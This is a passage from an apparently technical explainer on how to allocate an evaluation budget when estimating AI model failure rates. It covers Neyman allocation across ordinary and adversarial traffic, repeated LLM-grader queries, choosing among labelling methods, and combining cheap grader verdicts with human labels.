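and a reader can put in her own value. The evaluator should also give the standard error at each end of the plausible range, because it changes with w. With 24 probes and 760 labels, a typical result would be 2.3% with a standard error of 0.5 points if attacks make up 1% of traffic, and 3.4% with a standard error of 0.7 points if they make up 5%.

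Reporting failure rates for a range of attack shares matters most when the evaluator is comparing models. Suppose a second model fails on 2.5% of ordinary requests and 15% of attacks. The first model has the lower overall failure rate only if attacks make up less than 3.2% of traffic. An evaluator who reported both models at a single share of 1% would recommend the first without showing that the ranking reverses at higher shares.

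Two recent papers recommend or follow similar practices. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing scores weighted for a few standard deployment settings, with a separate result for rare, serious failures. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four benchmarks with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, calls the result illustrative, and reports how it changes under other weights. Those weights express priorities, so they can't be checked against logs the way traffic shares can. An evaluator with access to a deployment's logs has little excuse for guessing its traffic shares.

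### When the overall rate is not the aim

Nine probes are enough for estimating the overall failure rate because attacks contribute so little to it, but they are almost useless for estimating how often attacks succeed, since the standard error of that estimate is 15 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model resists attacks needs a different allocation.

When a survey needs results of known precision for certain subdivisions, Cochran advises treating each as a separate population. The traffic share then no longer affects the required sample size, which is S² divided by the variance the evaluator will accept. A standard error of 5 percentage points on the adversarial rate would take 0.21/0.0025 = 84 probes, costing $4,200. The remaining $800 would buy 160 labels, giving a standard error of 1.1 points on the ordinary rate.

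If she has no separate targets, she has to decide how to trade one error against another:

| What the evaluator minimises | Labels | Probes | Standard error, ordinary rate (points) | Standard error, adversarial rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the overall rate, with attacks at 1% of traffic | 910 | 9 | 0.46 | 15.3 |
| Sum of the two variances | 88 | 91 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| The larger of the two standard errors | 10 | 99 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
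| The larger standard error relative to its rate | 680 | 32 | 0.54 | 8.1 |

Minimising the sum is Neyman allocation with equal weights, but minimising the larger error gives a different formula. At the optimum the two standard errors are equal, because otherwise she could reduce the larger one by moving money from the more precise estimate to the less precise one. S²/n is then the same in both strata, so n is proportional to the variance S² rather than to S/√c. Price affects how many readings she can afford in total, but not the ratio between the strata.

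The result is a bad plan in this example, because the evaluator would buy only ten labels to estimate a rate of 2%, and there is an 82% chance that none of them would show a failure. A standard error of 4.4 points is tolerable when the rate is 30%, but it makes an estimate of a 2% rate useless. Measuring each standard error relative to its rate gives a more sensible plan, in which both standard errors are about 27% of their rates. By coincidence, this plan is close to the Neyman allocation for an adversarial share of 5%.

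### Repeated queries to one grader

Minimising the worst error makes more sense when all the quantities are on the same scale and each one matters separately. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) study such a case in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*. A language model used as a grader may score the same response differently each time, and the scores vary much more for some responses than for others. They treat each prompt-response pair as a stratum and ask how many times to query the grader about each pair to minimise the largest error in any average score.

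If the variances are known, their rule sends each new query to the pair whose variance, divided by its number of queries so far, is largest. This makes each pair's number of queries proportional to its variance, as in the worst-error row above. If the variances are unknown, the method first queries every pair equally often, then applies the same rule with a deliberately high estimate of each variance. The high estimates help prevent the method from neglecting a pair just because its first few scores were similar.

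They tested the method on 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored each response 30 times on each of four qualities, and the researchers simulated new queries by drawing from these scores. With 50,000 queries, the adaptive method's largest error was 16% to 36% lower than when every pair got the same number of queries. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error was 0.413 with equal numbers of queries and 0.265 with the adaptive method. Knowing the true variances would have given 0.263.

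Saha and colleagues say the method roughly halves the number of queries needed. Their results support this for four of the eight combinations of model and quality, where the adaptive method with 50,000 queries did at least as well as equal allocation with 100,000. In the other four, it did worse. They chose the setting that controls the length of the first phase because it performed well in these same experiments. With another setting, the advantage had almost vanished by 50,000 queries.

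The method estimates the grader's own average score for each response. Saha and colleagues call this the true score, assuming that the grader's errors average zero. They also report that correlation with human ratings rises with the number of queries, but correlation can't rule out a consistent bias, because a grader that scored every response one point too high would correlate just as well.

For an overall failure rate, repeated queries are usually a poor purchase even if the grader is unbiased. Let D be the variance between outputs in the grader's average verdict, and R the variance of repeated verdicts on one output. With n outputs chosen at random and m verdicts on each, the variance of the overall average is (D + R/m)/n. If the evaluator can afford N = nm verdicts in total, this equals

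(mD + R)/N

which is smallest when m is 1. She should ask for one verdict each on as many outputs as possible, unless producing the outputs is expensive.

### Sorting questions by a smaller model's uncertainty

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* estimates a model's error rate on a fixed pool of benchmark questions, using reference answers for only a few of them.

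The method takes a smaller, cheaper model's ten answers to each question, groups those that have the same meaning and calculates the *semantic entropy*, which is zero if all ten answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size, in order of entropy. For each stratum, let p be the average proportion of the ten answers that fall in the largest group. The number of labels is then proportional to

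N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where N is the number of questions in the stratum. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the larger model's errors. Without the added constant, a stratum where the small model always agrees with itself would get almost no labels, even though the larger model may still be wrong there.

The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the constant is larger than the term it adjusts. This means that, apart from rounding, no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, and the method departs only modestly from proportional allocation.

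With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with sampling questions uniformly, which corresponds to a typical error about 15% smaller. For equal precision on MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, it needed 144 labels where uniform sampling needed 200. Across four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels.

Some of this gain comes from the strata alone. In a test on MMLU-Redux, averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of uniform sampling. The method had 83.7%, and Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations had 82.8%. The gap between the last two is too small to interpret, because the simulations must contain noise of about five percentage points. At 100 labels, the method appeared to beat the true Neyman allocation by that much, which should be impossible apart from rounding.

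Knowing the variances helped more here than in the audit by Choi and colleagues. Neyman allocation reduced the mean squared error by about 9% relative to proportional allocation, compared with about 4% in that audit. The reduction was probably larger here because the zero-entropy stratum contains questions that the larger model almost always gets right.

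## Choosing among methods that estimate the same rate

Within one stratum, an evaluator may have several ways to measure the same failure rate. For example, two firms might offer to label the same traffic at different prices. If the methods are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on one of them.

### Why one method should get the whole budget

If a method costs c dollars per reading and its readings have variance σ², then b dollars buys b/c readings, and their average has variance cσ²/b. The method's *cost-variance product* is g = cσ². For the same spending, a method with a lower g gives an estimate with lower variance.

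If she spends money on several rivals, she should combine their averages by inverse-variance weighting. *Precision* is one over the variance, and with these weights the precisions of the separate averages add up:

precision = Σ b/g

where the sum is over the methods. Each dollar spent on a method adds 1/g to the precision, however much she has already spent on it. Strata behave differently, because each further dollar spent on a stratum reduces the variance by less than the one before, and at some point another stratum becomes the better purchase. With rivals that point never comes. If g(min) is the lowest product on offer and B is the budget,

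Σ b/g ≤ Σ b/g(min) = B/g(min)

and the two sides are equal only if all the money goes to methods whose product is g(min). The smallest possible variance is therefore g(min)/B. Splitting the budget is harmless only between methods that tie for the lowest product.

In this example, two methods cost the same and have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the budget covers 400 readings. Methods that estimate the same rate have no population shares, so the table uses Neyman's formula with equal shares.

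| Plan | Readings from the better method | Readings from the noisier method | Variance of the best combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the better method | 400 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | 0.0045 |
| Neyman's formula | 100 | 300 | 0.0075 |

Neyman's formula assigns 300 readings to the noisier method, but they add only as much precision as 33 more readings from the better one would. The evaluator therefore takes 400 readings in total and gets the same precision as 133 readings from the better method.

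Neyman's formula makes spending on each method proportional to σ√c, which is √g. For two methods with products g₁ and g₂, where g₂ is the larger, the resulting variance is √(g₁g₂)/B, which is √(g₂/g₁) times the best possible variance. This factor has no upper limit. It is 3 in the table, and it would be 10 if the second method had a standard deviation of 10.

Splitting the money equally is much safer. With K methods, the best one still gets B/K dollars, which alone provides a precision of B/(K × g(min)). The variance is therefore at most K times the best possible, however bad the other methods are. Neyman's formula never does better than an equal split, because it always gives more money to the methods with higher products.

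These comparisons assume that the evaluator weights the results properly. *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (Neufeld, György and colleagues, 2014) analyses the case where she takes a plain average of all the readings, regardless of method. If the methods cost the same, each reading from a worse method then adds to the error in proportion to how much that method's variance exceeds the best method's. In the example, a plain average under Neyman's split has a variance of 0.0175, seven times the best possible.

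A plain average of all the readings can be less precise than using one method alone, even when two methods tie on cost times variance. Suppose one method costs $1 per reading with a variance of 4, and the other costs $4 per reading with a variance of 1. If the evaluator spends $200 on each, inverse-variance weighting gives an estimate with a variance of 0.01, the same as spending all $400 on either method. The plain average gives 0.0136, because 200 of its 250 readings come from the noisier method. Neufeld and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined three versions of a statistical simulation that took different amounts of computing time. Weighting by inverse variance improved the results strikingly, even though they divided the time in the same way.

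### What changes when the weights are free

The variance formulas for strata and for rival methods that estimate the same rate look almost the same. In both cases the estimate is a weighted sum of averages with variance Σ a²σ²/n, where each average has weight a, sample size n and per-sample variance σ². Sbert and Elvira (2019), in *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling*, separate the problem of choosing sample sizes for fixed weights from that of choosing weights for fixed sample sizes. The best sample sizes in the first problem are proportional to aσ/√c (Neyman's formula), where c is the budget used per sample, and the best weights in the second are proportional to n/σ² (inverse-variance weighting).

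In stratified sampling, the population fixes each stratum's weight, so the evaluator chooses only the sample sizes. When several methods estimate the same rate, she also chooses the weights and can set a method's weight to zero.

Alternating between finding the best split and the best weights gradually moves the readings to the better method. In the 400-reading example, Neyman's formula with equal weights gives 100 readings to the better method and 300 to the noisier one. An evaluator who stops here has the best split for equal weights, but she had no reason to weight the methods equally. The best weights for 100 and 300 readings are 0.75 and 0.25, and the best split for those weights is 200 and 200. Repeating the two steps gives 300 and 100, then 360 and 40. The ratio of the better method's readings to the noisier one's triples each time, so the noisier method's share shrinks towards zero.

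### Yes-or-no readings differ only in cost

The variance of a yes-or-no reading, p(1 − p), depends only on its mean, p, so two unbiased yes-or-no methods for estimating the same failure rate have the same variance. The cheapest such method is therefore the best, and an evaluator doesn't need a pilot to compare variances. Neufeld and colleagues had to work around this equality in their experiments because they needed estimators with equal means and different variances.

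In the running example, human labels cost $5 each. If a second firm supplied equally accurate labels for $3 each, she could buy 1,667 of them instead of 1,000, and her standard error would fall from 0.44 to 0.34 percentage points.

If the true variances of two yes-or-no methods differ, at least one of the methods is biased. The grader's verdicts have a variance of 0.0452, against 0.0196 for human labels, only because the grader flags 4.74% of outputs when 2% fail. Using these two variances in an allocation formula treats evidence of bias as a difference in noise.

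Equal variances are weaker evidence, because a method can have the right average by coincidence. A grader that misses half of all failures and wrongly flags 1.02% of good outputs will flag 2% of outputs when 2% fail, so its verdicts will have the same variance as perfect labels. If the next model fails 4% of the time, the same grader will flag about 3%.

Variances can differ when readings are not just yes or no, for example because of reweighting. In the earlier importance sampling example, the evaluator drew half her sample from risky requests, so each failure counted as 0.2 or 1.8 instead of 1. Those readings have a variance of 0.0180, about 8% lower than simple random sampling gives at the same price.

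Bias correction has a larger effect. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, she could correct its verdicts with the formula used for imperfect human labels. The corrected verdicts would average 2%, with a variance of 0.0597. At $0.05 each, their cost-variance product would be 0.0030, about 33 times lower than the 0.098 for human labels. She should then spend the whole $5,000 on the grader, which would give a standard error of 0.08 percentage points.

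That conclusion depends heavily on the error rates. If the false-alarm rate is 3.5% instead of 3%, the corrected estimate will be 0.56 points too high, which is more than the standard error from 1,000 human labels. She would have to pay people to label outputs to measure the error rates precisely, and the corrected grader would then no longer be independent of the human labels.

Averaging several verdicts on each output also lowers the variance of a reading, but, as with repeated queries to one grader, it raises the cost by a larger factor than it lowers the variance. An evaluator who compared only variances would choose the averaged readings and get a less precise estimate from the same budget.

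### Choosing a grader for each item

The best method may differ from one output to another. Lee and colleagues study how to estimate the true scores of a fixed set of items within one budget, using several model graders with known prices. Each item is a prompt with a response, and its true score lies on a bounded scale. The graders are unbiased, but each one's variance differs from item to item and is unknown in advance. Saha and colleagues had studied the case of a single grader.

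Accuracy here depends on how we combine errors across items. Lee and colleagues use a family of measures with a parameter p, which is a chosen number, not a failure rate. At p = 2, the measure is the square root of the sum of squared errors. Higher values of p give more weight to the largest errors, and at p = ∞ only the largest error counts.

Their solution takes two steps. For each item, choose the grader with the lowest cost-variance product, and let g be that product. Then give each item a portion of the budget proportional to

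g^(p/(p + 2))

The first step is the single-method result, and it holds for every p. For the second step at p = 2, let b be the fraction of the budget spent on an item. Its score then has variance g/(bB), so the task is to minimise Σ g/b while the fractions add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ √g)² ≤ (Σ g/b)(Σ b) = Σ g/b

with equality when b is proportional to √g. Since √g equals σ√c, this is Neyman allocation across items, each with the same share. The formula returns because every item needs its own data, just as every stratum does. At p = ∞, spending is proportional to g itself, which equalises the errors, as in the worst-error plan for ordinary and adversarial traffic.

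For example, suppose grader A costs $1 a query and grader B costs $4. On an easy item both have a variance of 1, so A has the lower product of cost and variance, 1 against 4. On a hard item A's variance is 36 and B's is 4, so B has the lower product, 16 against 36. The square roots of the lower products are 1 and 4, so with $100 and p = 2, the evaluator spends $20 on the easy item and $80 on the hard one, which buys 20 queries for each. The variances of the two resulting estimates sum to 0.25. Asking both graders about both items ten times also costs $100, but the sum is then 0.41, even with the best weighting.

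An evaluator can use the same two steps with strata in place of items. Suppose specialists charge $20 to label a risky request, while general raters charge $5 but catch only 80% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of good outputs. If she knows those error rates exactly, she can correct the general raters' labels as before. Their cost per label times the variance of a corrected label is 1.02, against 1.96 for the specialists, so the general raters should label the risky requests. Neyman allocation across the two strata gives 335 labels to risky requests and 665 to routine ones, for a standard error of 0.43 points, down from 0.48 with specialists.

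### Learning the variances, and what the experiments show

Since the variances are unknown, Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot that queries every grader about every item the same number of times. They add a fixed amount to each estimated standard deviation and use the raised values in the two-step solution to allocate the remaining budget. The final scores use only readings taken after the pilot, so chance results in the pilot can't bias them.

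Like Saha and colleagues, Lee and colleagues raise their variance estimates so that a few identical scores in the pilot don't leave an item with almost no further queries. With several graders, identical scores that occur by chance could also make the formula choose the wrong grader. Lee and colleagues prove that for large budgets the main term of the error bound is the same as if the variances had been known from the start, and that no method can improve on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

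Richter (1960), in *Two-Stage Experiments for Estimating a Common Mean*, had already analysed a simpler design for two populations with the same mean. After a pilot on both, the experimenter takes all the remaining readings from the population with the smaller observed variance.

The word "large" matters in Lee and colleagues' guarantee. With 1,000 items, ten graders, a scale from 0 to 1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the amount added to each standard deviation would be 0.97 after 30 pilot queries per combination. No standard deviation on that scale can exceed 0.5, so the choice would depend mostly on price.

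Their synthetic experiment used those numbers of items and graders. The researchers drew true scores between 0.1 and 0.9, varied the variances widely, and set costs between 0.5 and 1.5 per query and budgets between 10 million and 90 million. The adaptive method beat equal numbers of queries and approached the result with known variances as the budget grew. Under the 5% assumption, a pilot sized by their formula would use about 36% of even the largest budget. A variant that assumes normally distributed scores and leaves out the addition did as well or better, but it has no proof for bounded scores.

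They also varied the relation between price and quality. The best grader was hardest to identify when noisy graders were cheap, because the products were then similar. But a wrong choice also increases the variance less in that case. If the chosen grader's product is 10% above the lowest, the variance for that item is only 10% higher at the same spending.

In the second experiment, three models rated HelpSteer2 responses on complexity, correctness, helpfulness and verbosity. Lee and colleagues simulated new queries by drawing from the stored scores, and set the same price for every grader. The adaptive method again had lower error than querying each grader equally often, in all twelve combinations of quality and error measure. But the errors levelled off above zero as the budget grew, which can't happen if the graders are unbiased.

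Lee and colleagues suggest that the graders' average scores may have differed from the scores used as the truth. They kept only the items on which all three graders had the same most common score, and treated that score as correct. A grader that gives an item a 4 60% of the time and a 3 otherwise has a most common score of 4 but an average of 3.6. More queries bring the estimate closer to 3.6, so the error settles at 0.4. The errors in the study levelled off in this way even though the researchers had removed the items on which the graders' most common scores differed, where bias was probably worse.

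For yes-or-no verdicts, assuming unbiased scores on every item means assuming that the grader never makes a mistake. If an output is a failure, its true score is 1, and verdicts of 0 or 1 can average 1 only if every verdict is 1. The assumption suits graded scores better, or cases where the quantity of interest is the proportion of qualified raters who would call the output a failure. An evaluator estimating an overall failure rate needs only the weaker assumption that errors cancel across the stratum.

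Many model graders can run without randomness and return the same verdict every time. Their variance on any one item is then zero, so their cost-variance product is also zero, even when the verdict is wrong. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries reveal little in this case. They also note that if every grader has some remaining bias, no number of scores can identify the truth without outside information.

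### Reasons to use more than one method

Fixed costs can change which method is best, but they don't justify a split. Suppose a new tool has half the cost-variance product of human labels and costs $3,000 to set up. With a $5,000 budget, the evaluator would have only $2,000 left for readings, and she would get a more precise estimate by spending the full $5,000 on labels. Above $6,000, the tool is the better choice. It is never best to pay the setup cost and then divide the rest between the two methods, because each remaining dollar adds more precision when spent on the tool.

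Capacity limits justify a split. If the firm that charges $3 can deliver only 800 labels before the deadline, the evaluator should buy all 800 and spend the remaining $2,600 on 520 labels at $5. Her standard error is then 0.39 points, compared with 0.34 without the limit and 0.44 from the expensive firm alone. With more methods, she buys all she can from the one with the lowest product of price and variance, then from the next lowest, until the money runs out. If a firm raises its price for larger orders, she should switch when the price of its next label, multiplied by the label's variance, exceeds the product for the next method.

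Readings she has already bought are also worth using, even from a method she has stopped buying, because the single-method result applies only to future spending. Kubokawa (1988), in *Inadmissibility of the Uncombined Two-Stage Estimator When Additional Samples Are Available*, proves for normally distributed readings that adding samples with the same mean and different variances improves on the usual two-stage estimate.

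Another exception arises when the methods are different ways of choosing inputs. Suppose the model fails only on two kinds of request, each 1% of traffic. One sampler draws the first kind half the time and the second kind 1% of the time, and another does the reverse. Either gives an unbiased estimate after reweighting, with a variance of 0.0098 per reading. Averaging their separate estimates does no better. But suppose the evaluator takes half her inputs from each sampler and weights each failure by its probability in traffic divided by its average probability under the two samplers. The variance then falls to 0.00038, about 25 times lower.

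The single-method proof doesn't cover this design because it assumes one weight for all of a method's readings. Here the weight depends on the input, so each sampler can make up for failures that the other rarely reaches. Sbert and Elvira study estimators of this kind. The guarantee for an equal split doesn't apply to them either. *Multiple importance sampling revisited* (Sbert, Havran and Szirmay-Kalos, 2018) corrects an earlier result by Eric Veach in computer graphics, where such estimators are common. Veach had concluded that changing the split among n techniques could improve the variance by little more than a factor of n, but his proof contained an error, and the gain can be larger. An evaluator can use this design only if she knows how likely both samplers were to draw each failure, so it won't work with most human red teams.

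The most common reason to pay for a second method is that the first may be biased. The single-method result assumes that it isn't, and an evaluator who follows the result will have no data with which to find out. She can check by comparing the methods' averages, but a small check may reveal little. For the two methods with standard deviations of 1 and 3:

| Readings (better / noisier) | Standard error of the combined estimate | Standard error of the difference between methods |
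|---|---|---|
| 400 / 0 | 0.050 | No comparison possible |
| 360 / 40 | 0.052 | 0.48 |
| 300 / 100 | 0.057 | 0.31 |
| 200 / 200 | 0.067 | 0.22 |
| 100 / 300 | 0.087 | 0.20 |

Spending a tenth of the budget on the check raises the standard error of the estimate by only 5%. But a bias would have to be nearly 1, about 18 times the standard error of the estimate, to reach two standard errors of the difference. The check can therefore catch a broken method, but it will miss smaller biases that are still large enough to ruin the result.

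Neyman's allocation, in the last row, is the worst plan for estimating the rate but the best for comparing the methods. Estimating the difference between the two methods requires data from both, with weights fixed at 1 and −1, so Neyman's formula applies again. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much of her budget to spend on estimating the rate and how much on checking the methods against each other.

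Agreement between the methods is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model graders often make the same mistakes because they share training data, architectures and prompts. Having a human check a model grader is therefore usually more useful than adding a second model.

The check also needs far fewer outputs if both methods judge the same ones, because much of the variation between outputs then cancels in the comparison. If people and the grader judged separate samples, the earlier check on the grader's bias would need about 345 outputs in each sample, instead of 160 shared ones. Judging the same outputs also shows how the grader's verdicts relate to the human labels, so the evaluator can use the labels to correct the grader instead of choosing between the two methods.

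## Using a cheap grader to support human labels

If people label some of the outputs the grader has judged, the evaluator can estimate the grader's average error and correct for it across a much larger set of verdicts. The grader can therefore be biased, as long as its verdicts are cheap and correlated with the human labels.

### Grading many outputs and labelling some

This is the two-phase sampling that Neyman described in 1938. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is, giving everyone in a sample a cheap screening test and only some of them a full diagnosis. Alonzo and Pepe (2003), in *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, apply it to depression among adolescents. Machine learning researchers call a modern version *prediction-powered inference*, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse for AI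 evaluation. In its simplest form, the evaluator

1. draws n outputs at random and buys a grader verdict on each,
2. picks m of them at random and buys a human label on each of those,
3. averages the label minus the verdict over the m labelled outputs, which estimates the correction the grader needs, and
4. adds this correction to the average verdict.

In the running example, the average verdict approaches 4.74% and the correction approaches −2.74 percentage points, so the estimate approaches 2%. The estimate would be right on average with any grader, even one that flagged outputs at random.

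Unfortunately, this correction can also be very imprecise. The grader and the human disagree on 3.14% of outputs, counting both false alarms and missed failures. The difference between label and verdict has a variance of 0.0306, compared with 0.0196 for a label alone. Using the correction would therefore give a worse estimate than ignoring the grader, even if the verdicts were free.

The problem is that the simple correction counts each flag as a whole failure. Only 38% of flagged outputs are failures, and so are 0.2% of unflagged ones. A flag raises the probability of failure by about 0.38, so it should count as 0.38 of a failure. Write H for the label, G for the verdict (1 for a failure or a flag, 0 otherwise) and b for this weight. The better estimate is

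estimate = average H (labelled outputs) + b × [average G (all graded outputs) − average G (labelled outputs)]

If the labelled outputs include too many flagged ones, they probably also include too many failures. The term in brackets corrects for this, and because it averages zero, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed b.

To find the variance, split each label into a part that the verdict predicts and a remainder:

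H = bG + e

Let s² be the variance of a label and r the correlation between label and verdict. The best b is the covariance of H and G divided by the variance of G, because this makes e uncorrelated with G. The predicted part bG then has variance s²r², and the remainder e has variance s²(1 − r²). Substituting the split into the estimate gives

estimate = average e (labelled outputs) + b × average G (all graded outputs)

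These two averages are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

V = s²[(1 − r²)/m + r²/n]

The labels have to estimate only the part of the failure rate that the verdicts can't predict. In the running example, the covariance is 0.018 − 0.02 × 0.0474 = 0.01705, so

r² = 0.01705²/(0.0196 × 0.0452) = 0.33

With the best weight, the variance is never higher than with the m labels alone. Dorner and colleagues also prove that when readings are yes-or-no and the labelled outputs are a random sample, no unbiased estimate from the same data has a lower variance.

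### How many outputs to label

Let c_H be the price of a human label and c_L the price of a grader verdict. The evaluator wants to minimise V while spending c_H m + c_L n = B. This is Neyman's problem again. The variance has two terms, each term shrinks only with its own sample, and neither sample can replace the other. Putting s√(1 − r²) and sr in place of the two strata's WS gives the best ratio of labels to verdicts:

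m/n = √((1 − r²)c_L/(r²c_H))

and the lowest variance the budget can buy:

V(min) = s²(√((1 − r²)c_H) + √(r²c_L))²/B

In the running example, m/n is 0.143, so the evaluator should label one graded output in seven. Her $5,000 would buy 1,000 labels alone, or about 6,540 verdicts and 935 labels. Buying both lowers the standard error from 0.44 to 0.39 percentage points and the variance by about 23%.

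The grader is worth buying only if V(min) is below s²c_H/B, the variance from spending everything on labels. Taking square roots and rearranging, this means

√((1 − r²)c_H) < √c_H − r√c_L

Squaring both sides and cancelling c_H leaves 2r√(c_Lc_H) < r²(c_L + c_H), and therefore

r² > 4c_Lc_H/(c_L + c_H)²

With verdicts at $0.05 and labels at $5, a grader is worth buying only if its r² exceeds 0.039. This grader's r² is well above that, and it would remain worth buying until its price rose to about $0.50 a verdict.

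Making the grader cheaper would help much less than making it more accurate. If its verdicts were free, the variance would fall by 33% instead of 23%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 3% to 1% at the current price would raise r² to 0.57 and lower the variance by 47%.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best labelling rate from the average squared gap between the cheap rating and the expensive one. With this grader's raw verdicts, the gap is 0.0314, which exceeds the variance of a label, so their rule would send every output to a human. If the evaluator first replaces each flag with 0.38 and each pass with 0.002, the gap falls to 0.0132 and the rule sends one output in seven, as above. Their cutoff for using the grader is also looser, at an r² of about 0.01, because they compare their method with a plan that labels every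 output and still pays for the verdicts. An evaluator who can drop the grader should use the stricter cutoff.

Landesberg and Narayan obtain the same formula for scores on a continuous scale and call it the Square Root Allocation Law. In their benchmark, the judge cost about a sixteenth as much as the stronger model that supplied the reference scores. They had reference scores for 50 of 1,000 responses, or 5%, and about 90% of the variance came from calibrating the judge on so few reference scores. According to their formula, the best share is 17%, and moving to it without spending more would lower the variance by about a quarter. They defend the 5% share as a way to save money, since it was enough to rank the systems well.

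They also give a simple check for use after a trial run. At the best split, the labelled sample's share of the variance equals the share of the money spent on labels. Both shares are 93% in the running example. In their benchmark, the reference scores took about 44% of the money but contributed 90% of the variance, so they should have bought more reference scores.

glide's *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for a statistics package, works through a simulated case with $10 labels, $0.05 verdicts and $6,000. The whole budget would buy 600 labels. After labelling and grading 150 conversations to learn how reliable the judge is, the program chose a labelling rate of about 9% for the rest and ended with 575 labels and 4,819 verdicts. The standard error was about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 for 600 labels. The gain is modest, but it cost only 25 labels.

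An evaluator may instead start from the precision she needs. Kim asks how far a grader's verdicts can reduce the number of human ratings required to reach it. However many verdicts the evaluator buys, she still needs at least a fraction 1 − r² of the human ratings she would need without a grader. In Kim's earlier example that minimum is 60, so the plan with 65 human ratings is close to it. Extra verdicts help less when the grader is poor. To match the precision of 100 human ratings alone, doubling the verdicts from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 if r² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1. In the running example, the evaluator would need at least 671 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 without a grader.

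### When the grader is no more accurate than the model

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. If the grader agrees with the reference labels on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model is correct, then r² is at most 0.5. In that case, correcting the grader's verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed.

The reason is easiest to see with a grader that catches every failure. All of its mistakes are false alarms, so if it makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of the outputs it flags are not failures.

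This limit applies to the grader in the running example because the grader is right on 96.9% of outputs, while the model succeeds on 98%. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the grader, each human label would be worth only 1/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 1.5 labels used without a grader. Escaping the limit is harder with a safer model: if the model failed on 0.5% of outputs, the grader would have to be more than 99.5% accurate.

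High agreement with the human labels doesn't guarantee any saving. If the true failure rate were 2%, a grader that flagged a random 2% of outputs would have no bias and would agree with the labels 96% of the time. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the labels, so the evaluator would gain nothing from buying them.

In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, and often far below, except when the grader was much stronger than the model it evaluated. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier studies of these corrections rarely gained more than the equivalent of 50% more labels, and never as much as 100%. The models tested are now old, but the proof depends on how the grader's accuracy compares with the evaluated model's, not on which models are used. An evaluator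 can hope for larger savings where failures are easier to recognise than to avoid.

### Choosing which outputs to label

So far, every graded output has had the same chance of getting a human label. That wastes most of the labels, since about 95% of them go to unflagged outputs, nearly all of which are good. The evaluator already has the grader's verdicts, so she can split the outputs into flagged and unflagged strata and choose a labelling rate for each.

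Let W and S be the share of outputs and the standard deviation of a label in each stratum, as before. If m labels are divided between the strata by Neyman's formula, the variance is

V = s²r²/n + (ΣWS)²/m

The second term is the usual one for Neyman allocation. The first is there because she has to estimate the strata's shares from n verdicts. Minimising V under the budget gives the following plan:

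| | Share of outputs | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Outputs graded | Outputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.74% | 38% | 0.485 | 510 | 310 |
| Unflagged | 95.26% | 0.2% | 0.046 | 10,240 | 580 |

The evaluator buys about 10,750 verdicts and 890 labels. Her standard error is 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.39 when she picks the labelled outputs at random and 0.44 with labels alone. Her variance is 72% lower than with labels alone. She would need about 3,500 labels, costing $17,600, to match that standard error without the grader.

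All of the improvement over 0.39 comes from the unequal labelling rates, because labelling the same fraction of both strata would give exactly the variance of the earlier design. Neyman's formula matters much more here than in the benchmark audits because the strata's standard deviations differ by a factor of more than ten. She therefore labels about 60% of flagged outputs and 6% of unflagged ones.

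She doesn't have to hit these rates exactly. If she grades 7,000 outputs, labels every flagged one and spends the rest of her budget labeling about 600 unflagged ones, her standard error is still 0.24 points. This plan is easier to explain to raters, and she doesn't need to know the best rate for flagged outputs.

She must weight the strata by their shares when she computes the estimate. The unweighted failure rate among the 890 labelled outputs would be about 13%, because she deliberately labelled so many flagged ones. If she labelled only flagged outputs and assumed the rest were good, she would report 1.8% and miss every failure that the grader missed. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias, and *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that the analysis has to account for how the first test selected people for the second.

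### Missed failures

Labelling by verdict is weakest in the unflagged stratum. Failures that the grader missed make up only a tenth of all failures, but uncertainty about them contributes 58% of the variance. The 580 unflagged labels would contain about 1.2 missed failures on average, and 29% of the time they would contain none. Each missed failure the raters find raises the estimate by 0.16 points, while each failure they find among the flagged outputs raises it by 0.015. The estimate is therefore right on average, but one or two missed failures can change it a lot. A pilot with no missed failures is especially dangerous, because the evaluator may conclude that this stratum needs no labels.

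The next table covers the same grader at the same prices for other failure rates. The last two columns compare the variance with that of labels alone.

| True failure rate | r² | Reduction in variance, labels placed at random | Reduction in variance, labels placed by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.11 | 5% | 74% |
| 2% | 0.33 | 23% | 72% |
| 11% | 0.67 | 57% | 69% |

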